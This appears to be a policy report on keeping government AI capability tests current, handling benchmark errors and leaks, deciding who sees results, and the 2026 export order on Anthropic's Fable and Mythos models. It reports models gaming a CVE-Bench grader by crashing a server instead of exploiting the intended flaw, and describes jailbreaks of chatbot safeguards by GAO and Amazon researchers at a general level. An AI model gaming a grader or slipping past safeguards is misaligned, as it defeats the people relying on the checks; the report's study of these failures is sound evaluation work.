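| 16 hours | 2 hours | 24 months | 14 months |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 16 months | 9 months |
| 32 hours | 2 hours | 32 months | 19 months |
| 12 hours | 16 minutes | 44 months | 26 months |

The bottom row uses UK AISI's actual suite, whose longest task takes 12 hours, and its estimate of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. By May 2026, about eight months later, the newest models were at the limit of what the suite could measure. The suite had lasted less than a third as long as even the faster trend would predict.

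Making tasks longer is a poor way to gain time. Raising the limit from 16 hours to 32 extends the test set's useful life by only one doubling time, and it doubles the time an expert needs to check a new task. If the doubling time is 4.7 months and the new task takes five months to build, the agency gains no time.

Given those same figures, the agency can avoid a gap by starting on the replacement before models can complete tasks half as long as the longest one in the set. If the longest task takes 16 hours, the agency should start when models can complete tasks of between seven and eight hours.

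A set often becomes uninformative before models reach its longest task because, like UK AISI's, it has few tasks close to that length. If the testers in the example treated eight hours as the real limit, the set would last 16 months on the slower trend and nine on the faster one. The formula covers only saturation, and a leak of the answers could make a test useless in a day.

UK AISI limits each attempt at a task in its suite to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

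### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Answers in the training data | Outsiders cannot look for mistakes |
| Generated variants | Memorised or copied answers | The model may still know the method |
| Harder tiers | Saturation | Slow to build, and experts may misjudge the difficulty |
| Scheduled replacement | Changed threats and unnoticed leaks | Interrupts comparisons over time |
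| Retirement | False confidence in an old test | Loses a familiar reference point |

Hidden tasks are useful only while they stay hidden. When a government agency sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may keep a record of them. The agency therefore needs either a firm agreement that the developer will delete the tasks or a copy of the model on its own machines. It will still need harder tasks eventually, because models will improve even if the tasks stay secret.

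Software can generate variants of a task by changing its details. The simplest way to vary a hacking challenge is to change the secret answer for every run. If CAISI had done this with Cybench, an answer copied from a website would have failed. A model could still have followed the website's explanation of how to find the answer, so a stronger variant would also move or alter the security flaw. Testers then have to confirm that each variant is solvable and about as hard as the original, which takes up some of the time saved by generating variants automatically.

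Irregular uses harder tiers in FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It solved none at the top level, elite, which leaves room to measure future models. The labels below elite are less reliable, because Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did slightly better on hard challenges (17%) than on easy ones (14%). Chance may explain some of this, but a government should check the order of difficulty with several models before basing a threshold on it.

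UK AISI has also made its cyber tests harder. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), it moved from public hacking competitions to its own simulated networks, or ranges, because the competitions were too simple and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. The NCSC advised on the harder ranges that followed "The Last Ones", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The institute has been slower to add defenders, who were still missing from its ranges in mid-2026 and from Zero Energy in December. Adding them would make the tests harder and more realistic, so it is probably a better use of effort than lengthening the attack.

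With scheduled replacement, an agency replaces some tasks on fixed dates even if nothing seems wrong with them. For example, if it replaced the oldest quarter every six months, no task would be used for more than two years. To keep results comparable, it should run the old and new tasks on the same models at each change. Otherwise, the effect of new tasks can be mistaken for a change in the models, as may have happened with CAISI's estimates of how far Chinese models lag.

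An agency can keep using a test for some purposes after retiring it for others. "The Last Ones" is now too easy to rank the leading models reliably, but it can still measure open-weight models, which are some months behind. Haigh expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027, and Zero Energy could then show when the first one arrives. If a test contains nothing dangerous, the agency can publish it once it has no further use, so that outsiders can check whether the old results were sound.

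### NIST's private testbed and draft guidance

On 24 July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), its platform for grading models on private, or "sequestered", data (NIST, 2026). An organisation submits an original dataset that others cannot see and a task to perform on it. Developers submit their models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and publishes the scores, with a measure of uncertainty, on a leaderboard. The organisation learns how good leading models are at its own problem without running the tests or releasing its data.

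AITE's first three tasks involve quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, according to NIST's *FAQs*. It is not a national security programme. It opened with results from only one model, and NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. The plans provide for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, so the platform could not hold classified threat data. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, which would be awkward for a developer with 30 days before a release.

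The design could still be useful to security agencies because it lets an organisation with good data contribute a test even if it lacks the computers or staff to evaluate models. A steady supply of contributors would also help keep the tests current. TRAINS members could use a classified version in the same way. They would need many more tasks than AITE has now, because NIST warns that results on so few tasks are weak evidence of how a model will perform on others.

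CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST's draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance, which still seems to be a draft, covers choosing an evaluation's purpose and benchmarks, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed CAISI to research on the reliability of AI agents. When models' average scores become similar, it is useful to measure reliability too, because a model that solves a task every time may be more dangerous than one that solves it nine times in ten.

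The international network of government AI institutes, now called NAAIMES, published its own advice in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The advice does not cover how to build an evaluation, test safeguards or test AI agents. For agent tests, it refers readers to NIST's draft and other work. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST issued another draft in August with a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations. An agency that followed all this advice would probably still have to decide for itself when to renew its tests.

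### Finding the mistakes in public and secret tests

Some tests contain errors from the start that people find only after years of use. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Specialists had written the problems, but 42% had errors.

SWE-Bench Verified has similar problems. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138 rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any faults in the tasks OpenAI didn't examine. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Its own models are tested on this benchmark, so it was not a neutral auditor, but the tasks are public and anyone can check its findings. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

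CAISI was still using SWE-Bench Verified in May, when it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the 82 faulty tasks rejected every correct solution, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be about 84%. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%, both so close to that limit that the difference is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

Other faults inflate scores. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring software counted this as a success because it checked only whether the server was down. Several other models found similar shortcuts. CAISI calls this grader gaming. It is likely to become more common as models get better at finding weaknesses in software, including the scoring software.

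CAISI's version of CVE-Bench combines some of the public tasks with private ones. After the public version's developers closed several loopholes, CAISI planned to adopt their changes. This arrangement lets CAISI use outside researchers' fixes while keeping some tasks that models have not seen. It is sensible wherever the tasks are not dangerous to publish.

A fully classified test gets no such help unless somebody arranges it. Suppose a model is covered if it scores at least 50%, but a sixth of the tasks reject correct solutions. A model that can solve 55% of the tasks would score about 46% and would not be covered. A loophole in the scoring could have the opposite effect and cause a harmless model to be covered.

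Hickok (2026) points out in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

An agency can look for mistakes in its tests without publishing anything. Cleared experts from outside the team could solve each task by hand, which would expose tasks that reject good answers. They could also read the transcripts of successful runs to find loopholes. Much of this work need not be slow. CAISI used a language model for the first search of its records, and people then confirmed the successful cases of cheating. CAISI acknowledges that this method may miss some cases. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors could both solve the tasks and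 read the transcripts.

### Paying for upkeep

Governments usually have to fund the upkeep of tests from the same budget as new ones. A demanding test that took five specialists five months to build, at $15,000 a month each, would cost $375,000. Replacing one such test in each of cyber, biology and chemistry twice a year would then cost $2.25 million, more than a fifth of the $10 million a year that the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported for CAISI. These costs are illustrative, but they suggest that CAISI could not renew many tests of this kind by itself. UK AISI, with about eight times the money, could do so more easily.

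Executive Order 14409 is to be carried out "subject to the availability of appropriations" and sets aside no money for maintaining the tests. The NSA and the other agencies therefore have to pay for this from their existing budgets. The NSA can probably afford it, but outsiders cannot check whether it is spending enough.

University research grants tend to pay for making a new benchmark, and the researchers may be working on other projects by the time it needs repairs. Upkeep then depends on their spare time or on another funder. If a government relies on an academic benchmark, it would make sense to pay its creators a modest yearly sum to fix errors and replace leaked tasks. That would cost much less than building a substitute, and the government would hear early if they planned to stop.

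Allied governments could also share the work of renewing tests. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on best practices and share research. Partners could go further by each renewing the tests in one field. They would have to weigh the work saved against the greater chance of a leak, since more people would hold copies of the tests.

### How the classified American tests change

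President Trump's AI Action Plan called for agencies to "build, maintain, and update as necessary" national security evaluations of AI models, and NIST (2026) listed this task among its responsibilities in a March presentation. For cyber evaluations, Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to "develop and maintain" a process. Neither document sets a timetable for revisions or specifies what should prompt them. The earlier order to regularly update NNSA's automated nuclear tests disappeared from public policy when the president rescinded NSM-25.

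Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the secret cyber testing framework contains little worth keeping secret yet, because the science of testing these models is so new. If so, the first version of the benchmark will need frequent changes.

Outsiders do not know who decides that a classified task is out of date, whether the NSA retests older models after a revision, or whether the threshold changes with the tasks. The agencies could answer part of this by publishing the date of each revision and the share of tasks they replaced. An enemy would learn almost nothing from this, but a developer could tell whether an earlier result for its model was still valid.

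## Deciding who sees the results

After a test, officials have to decide who receives the score, who receives the details behind it, and when. American officials published some of their results until May 2026. Since then they have kept most results private, along with the rules of the new testing scheme. Britain still publishes results for named models.

### What each reader needs

| Reader | Needs | Can usually do without |
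|---|---|---|
| The developer | The version and conditions of the test, and records of the runs in which the model did something dangerous | The intelligence behind the test |
| Other agencies | What the model can do, how soon attackers might have it and which systems are exposed | The developer's trade secrets |
| Legislators | How many models officials tested, what they decided and whether the tests are sound | Working attack methods |
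| Allied governments | Enough detail to compare the result with their own and prepare defences | The names of intelligence sources |
| Outside researchers | Methods, margins of error and a few harmless sample tasks | Tasks still in use, and their answers |
| The public, including customers | Which products officials tested, what they found and what to do about it | Almost all the technical detail |

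The developer needs the most detail because its engineers have to reproduce a fault before they can fix it. If they learn only that the model "failed on chemistry", they may block the whole subject, which would annoy users who mean no harm and could leave the fault in place. Classified results are harder to pass on because the developer may have few engineers with clearances. Testers can instead write a less sensitive description of the problem, as NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs.

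Customers need much less, but knowing only that the government had tested a product would not help them much. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out that they would not know which tests the government ran, what counted as passing or how one model compared with another. De Mooy suggests letting companies advertise that a model has completed the government's 30-day review, as a reward for taking part. Without a published standard, many buyers would take this for official approval, though it might mean only that officials had a chance to examine the model.

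### CAISI's publications before and after the halt

The American government has published findings from pre-release tests of American companies' models before. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and UK AISI jointly reported on Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later public reports focused on Chinese models and used American ones mainly for comparison. CAISI published only a small share of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026, so the public already saw little of its work before the order to stop.

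The Wall Street Journal reported that order on 9 June, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the report and describes a pause while officials implement Executive Order 14409. The reported motive was a growing fear that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

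On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which his office released, he argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure products. He praised the NSA's expertise, did not object to its new role, and wanted it to work with CAISI.

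CAISI still published some assessments during the halt, of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and, with UK AISI, of Kimi K3 six days later. Both models came from Chinese companies. Officials may have made an exception for reports on foreign rivals' models, or for models that anyone could already download or would soon be able to. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The pause also continued after the reported reason for it no longer applied. Officials finished the testing framework by the start of August, but on 8 November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needed secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy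 and civil rights.

Some related material has come out since July:

- 15 September: records about the framework from the White House science office, with almost everything blacked out.
- 16 October: the voluntary practices for AI incidents that CAISI helped to write.
- 28 October: DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI made with CAISI. According to FedScoop, Scale has held the questions back so that models cannot learn them.
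- 30 October: a list of 30 government records about the framework, all of them withheld.
- 18 November: a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), on its own secret tests of four AI products.

None of these is a CAISI evaluation of a named American model.

### The seven-page framework

The framework, which is separate from the classified benchmark, sets the rules of the voluntary scheme, such as who gets a model and on what terms. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. Constantin wrote at the time that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not.

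Some details of the framework leaked within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes people who attended or heard about the briefings. They said the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The government would store models in high-security environments, limit which of its employees could use them and log who did. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions close to final release. Testing these versions makes the results more relevant to the product people will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix problems.

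Most of this seems unlikely to help an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of them, Kirsten Gillibrand, said companies needed clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates from the White House", according to Fortune (2026). On 10 September, a week after the deadline, CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished.

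By then 28 organisations had asked the president to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) has signatures from groups that seldom agree, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

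That complaint has some support, because three companies helped shape rules that some of their competitors could not read. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They asked that developers stay free to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on users, and the White House agreed.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four government bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The group says it supports rigorous testing but wants to know how officials decide which models to approve (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) asked for expedited disclosure. TechRadar reported that a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn’t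 mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The White House science office quickly produced 132 pages. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found almost nothing legible in them beyond the names of two officials. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the group and the government reached an agreement over key documents in September, but that the government then declined to produce them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the list attached to it.

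| Withheld records | Pages | Government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a law on sharing cyber threat information; privileged communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the same cyber law; confidential business information |

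Even without the messages' contents, their dates show that officials were approving trusted partners at least five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The earliest message is from the day before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

The government has a fairly good case for withholding those messages, because it says the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Its case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so Constantin's description was wrong, officials classified the document later, or only part of it is classified. The government also claimed it could not separate out any part for release, which is hard to reconcile with the routine precautions that leaked. The cyber law mainly protects threat information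 that companies share with the government, so it applies less clearly to rules written by officials.

Privilege could be a stronger argument because it can protect the president's communications even after a decision. But in 2013 a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development, partly because officials had already circulated it widely to carry it out. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the framework by 6 November.

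### What Britain publishes and keeps back

UK AISI's policy, set out in February 2024, was to publish a selection of its results, withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could use them to manipulate a test. At first it also hid the models' identities, using the names of colours for five leading models in its May 2024 results.

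By 2026 UK AISI was naming models and giving much more detail. In its Zero Energy results, it reported how many attempts each model made, what they cost, which protections were missing, and that a router mistake had opened a shorter path. A sceptic can use those last two facts to argue that the result exaggerates the danger. UK AISI also publishes work on methods, including technical guidance on gaps in evaluation, which Daws (2026) reported in October in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

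It keeps its most sensitive questions and answers private. Its 2026 reports on named models were mainly about cyber, where it can describe an attack on a fictional company without giving anyone a weapon. Useful detail about a model's help with a pathogen is harder to publish safely. Some of its findings about safeguards are published only in the developers' own documents.

The timing of publication also matters. The public saw the Zero Energy findings two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. Publishing after release protects an unreleased product and gives the developer time to respond, but early customers have to decide whether to buy the model before they can see the findings.

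Readers also cannot tell how UK AISI selects what to publish. It had tested more than 30 models by the spring of 2026. Because it depends on developers' goodwill, it has some reason to leave out embarrassing findings, though there is no sign that it has done so. It could reassure people by listing every model it has tested, with the date and subject of each test, even when it keeps the findings private.

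The two countries may differ less in their secret work, because Britain's intelligence agencies may run their own classified tests and outsiders would not necessarily know.

### What secrecy protects

If testers discover that one model can reliably get past a widely used type of security software and publish the finding, criminals learn which model to use and which defence to attack. Without that information, they might have to try many combinations of models and defences. The danger is greater in biology, where defenders cannot fix a weakness by sending out a software update. A foreign spy could also use a published result to identify which unreleased model is worth stealing.

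Publishing the tasks themselves would let models learn the answers, which would spoil the test. Campus Technology adds that attackers could use a detailed benchmark of offensive skills to assess and improve their own systems.

Another reason to keep results confidential is that agencies need developers to cooperate. Most developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and a company that expects a damaging public report might stop. An agency could learn more about dangerous models by promising confidentiality than by publishing everything about the few models it could still get.

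These arguments support withholding tasks, attack methods and results for unreleased models. They are weaker for a headline score on a model already on sale, because attackers can try the model themselves and its developer has probably advertised its abilities. Publishing that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts tells a criminal little, but it gives a company that has been slow to install security updates a good reason to install them faster.

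### What disclosure makes possible

Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes like those in FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified. Researchers can also build on the results. For example, they can check whether a score on a cheap public test predicts success on an expensive private one, but they need scores for named models.

A developer that sees how a test worked can object to it, as happened with GAO's report of November 2026. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past the safeguards of all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. All the companies responded in writing. Anthropic argued that the tests captured a single point in time, were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons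 between products, and GAO agreed. OpenAI asked which details in the attack plans had come from ChatGPT, a fair question because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. GAO referred OpenAI to the report's methodology but maintained that ChatGPT had provided information an attacker could use.

Readers therefore got a serious warning together with its limits. In a secret process, an official might have seen only the warning.

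Secrecy also makes the process easier to abuse. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and the centre is a political opponent of the administration, but such abuse could happen under any president. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, argues in a statement published by Marcus that secrecy encourages corruption and allows honest mistakes that more openness could have prevented.

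### Between full publication and silence

GAO's report is also an example of partial disclosure. GAO finished it on 16 October and released it on 18 November. It named the four products and described what happened in each test, but did not identify which product each description was about. It also left out the prompts, the methods of getting past the safeguards and the specific recipes, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

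GAO's investigators randomly assigned two products the task of planning a bomb and two the task of planning an attack on the electricity grid. GAO did not disclose which products got which task, so a would-be bomber could not learn which ones had helped with bombs. It did tell the public that the safeguards on all four had failed, each in less than 12 hours of testing. The companies could get more detail, and GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of them.

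Customers could not tell whether one product had resisted longer than another, but with one test per product, that comparison would have been unreliable anyway. The missing prompts are a greater loss to researchers, who cannot repeat the work without them.

De Mooy proposes keeping specific technical findings from the classified American tests secret, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The government would publish its criteria, keep the tasks secret, and release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If a review led to restrictions, it would promptly announce them and give its reasons.

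Officials might object that yearly figures would identify individual companies. If the NSA reviewed eight models from four developers and restricted one, people in the industry could probably guess which one, but they would usually know already because customers notice when a company delays or limits a launch. The greater weakness is that yearly figures would come too late for anyone to respond to a particular model, so they would mainly be useful for overseeing the agencies.

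Delaying publication gives defenders less time to prepare, and that loss can be estimated. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a software flaw before describing it publicly, and an evaluator could treat a dangerous finding the same way. But CAISI estimated in July that a leading open-weight model was only about four months behind the leading models in cyber. If that gap holds, a 90-day delay leaves defenders about one month to prepare before anybody can download a model with similar abilities, and a six-month delay leaves none. It would be better to publish the headline result and defensive advice when the model goes on sale, and delay only the details that an attacker could copy.

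Closed briefings let legislators ask about secret tasks and thresholds. The senators suggested a public answer with a classified annex, which is a sensible format because it forces officials to justify each thing they leave out of the public part. But legislators at a briefing depend on what the agency chooses to tell them, and they cannot ask an outside expert to check a classified claim.

An auditor with clearances could check claims about a secret benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centres, which have the technical skills but work for government agencies. GAO answers to Congress and has now tested AI products itself, though it has historically found intelligence agencies harder to audit than civilian ones. Either could examine the benchmark and publish a short opinion, stating for example how many tasks it checked and what share had errors,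 without describing any task. A developer or senator would then have some independent evidence of whether the scores were sound.

Any such arrangement also needs a consequence for officials who do not report. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should trigger notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that the arrangement should eventually expire unless legislators renew it. Congress would have to pass a law to make the expiry binding. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's tests and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing on AI risks in the new Congress.

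### Sharing results between governments

Governments can share their methods, their findings or the models themselves, and each requires more trust than the last. The international network of AI institutes has mostly shared methods. It began work in November 2024 with ten members, including the European Union, Singapore, Japan and Kenya, and was later renamed the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

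In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made things up when answering from a given text. In a later exercise in 2025, members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyber tasks. They wanted to learn how choices of method affect results, not to rank the models.

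Such exercises suit a group of varied countries because no member has to reveal secrets. They help members produce comparable scores, but a government cannot use them to determine whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

The most sensitive cooperation is between smaller groups. When CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3, they combined a public benchmark with UK AISI's private network, "The Last Ones". They published the results during the American halt, so the halt did not end their joint work. Joint assessments can save effort and let each institute check the other. A finding signed by both may also be harder for either government to suppress.

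The American framework could limit what developers show other governments. Axios reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

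Later events suggest that the framework does not ban all early access for foreign governments, which partly answers his question. OpenAI said that UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, more than three months after officials completed the framework. But OpenAI may have needed permission, or the model may not have gone through the scheme.

A rule about timing could restrict an ally almost as much as a ban. Suppose the American government takes its full 30 days, trusted partners get the model next, and the public launch follows two weeks later. If UK AISI counts as a trusted partner, it has two weeks before launch, which is enough for a light round of automated tests and a report but not for much manual testing. If it doesn't, it can't start until launch day. Developers could avoid this if the framework let them give both governments the model at the same time.

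The administration can also restrict access outside the framework through export controls, like those it placed on Anthropic's models in June. These controls limit the transfer of technology to foreigners, so a developer may need a licence to give a controlled model to an ally's testers.

Governments have to share classified findings through their intelligence agencies. A developer cannot pass an NSA assessment to the UK government, even if the developer is allowed to read it. The NSA could give it to GCHQ, since the two agencies have exchanged intelligence for decades, and GCHQ could brief cleared staff at UK AISI. Australia and Canada have similar arrangements with the United States. Most other members of the network do not, so they would have to rely on published results or run their own tests.

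The European Union could face a more direct conflict, because the Commission can demand documents from developers under the AI Act, while the American order calls for nondisclosure conditions on its reviews. If those conditions cover whether a review took place or what it found, a developer might be unable to answer the Commission fully without breaking its agreement with the US government. Neither the developer nor the Commission can plan for this while the framework stays secret.

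## Turning results into policy decisions

A government that finds a dangerous ability in a model can ask the developer to fix it, delay or limit the release, restrict exports, stop buying the product, warn the public or enforce a legal duty. Governments took most of these steps in 2026, though not always because of a test. An evaluation caused a decision only if the result came first, officials knew about it, and they would have acted differently without it. The dates of results and decisions are often public, but what officials knew and why they acted are usually secret.

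| Route | Main example | Part played by a government evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix before release | Weaknesses that UK AISI found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Direct, since the testers found the weaknesses |
| Limited release | GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Probably affected when the limits ended, not why they began |
| Export control | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No public evidence that it caused the order, but it affected the terms for lifting it |
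| Purchasing | The federal ban on Anthropic's products, 2026 | None known; the dispute was about contract terms |
| Public warning | British advice after Zero Energy; American statement on cryptography, December 2026 | Direct in Britain; American officials assessed discoveries that companies had reported |
| Legal duty | The EU's AI Act | Can lead to restrictions or a fine since August 2026 |

The link between evaluation results and action is clearest for fixes made before release. Developers' own documents credit UK AISI with finding specific vulnerabilities, and companies have little reason to invent flaws in their products. There is no way to know whether the companies' staff would soon have found the same vulnerabilities themselves.

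### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

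Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the approach may have been less accidental than it sounds.

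The two sides give different accounts of the next day. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, officials say they spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and one called the export controls "a last resort". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat.

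Shortly after 5 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. This applied even inside the United States, because American export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own employees are foreign. By 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

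### Did a government test cause the order?

The public evidence suggests that government testing did not prompt the decision, at least not directly. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days earlier, and the government let the launch go ahead. The immediate trigger was a private company's finding, which its chief executive passed on. Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, and Anthropic said that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

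Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports a US official's statement that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The article does not give the date or results of the tests, or name the agency that ran them. The tests could have contributed to the order, perhaps by confirming Amazon's finding, only if they took place before Friday evening.

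Officials already had other reasons for concern. The NSA had been testing an earlier Mythos model since the spring, so it knew what Fable could do without its safeguards. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials also trusted Anthropic less after it added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with it. The jailbreak may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

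A simple test of whether weaker models can find the same software flaws could have settled much of the argument. If they can, a jailbreak that gets Fable to find them adds little danger. Anthropic ran this test and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

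Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Other security experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness. CAISI had agreements with several of those companies and could probably have compared the models within days.

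The administration still had some reason to worry. One gap in the safeguards might have been a sign of others, and Anthropic considered the unprotected model too dangerous for general release. A short pause while CAISI checked the finding would have been easy to defend. But the order was broader and also covered Mythos 5, even though bypassing Fable's safeguards revealed nothing new about a version that had fewer of them.

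### How Fable and Mythos came back

Testing had more influence on the lifting of the controls. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged the changes inadequate, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to a weaker model.

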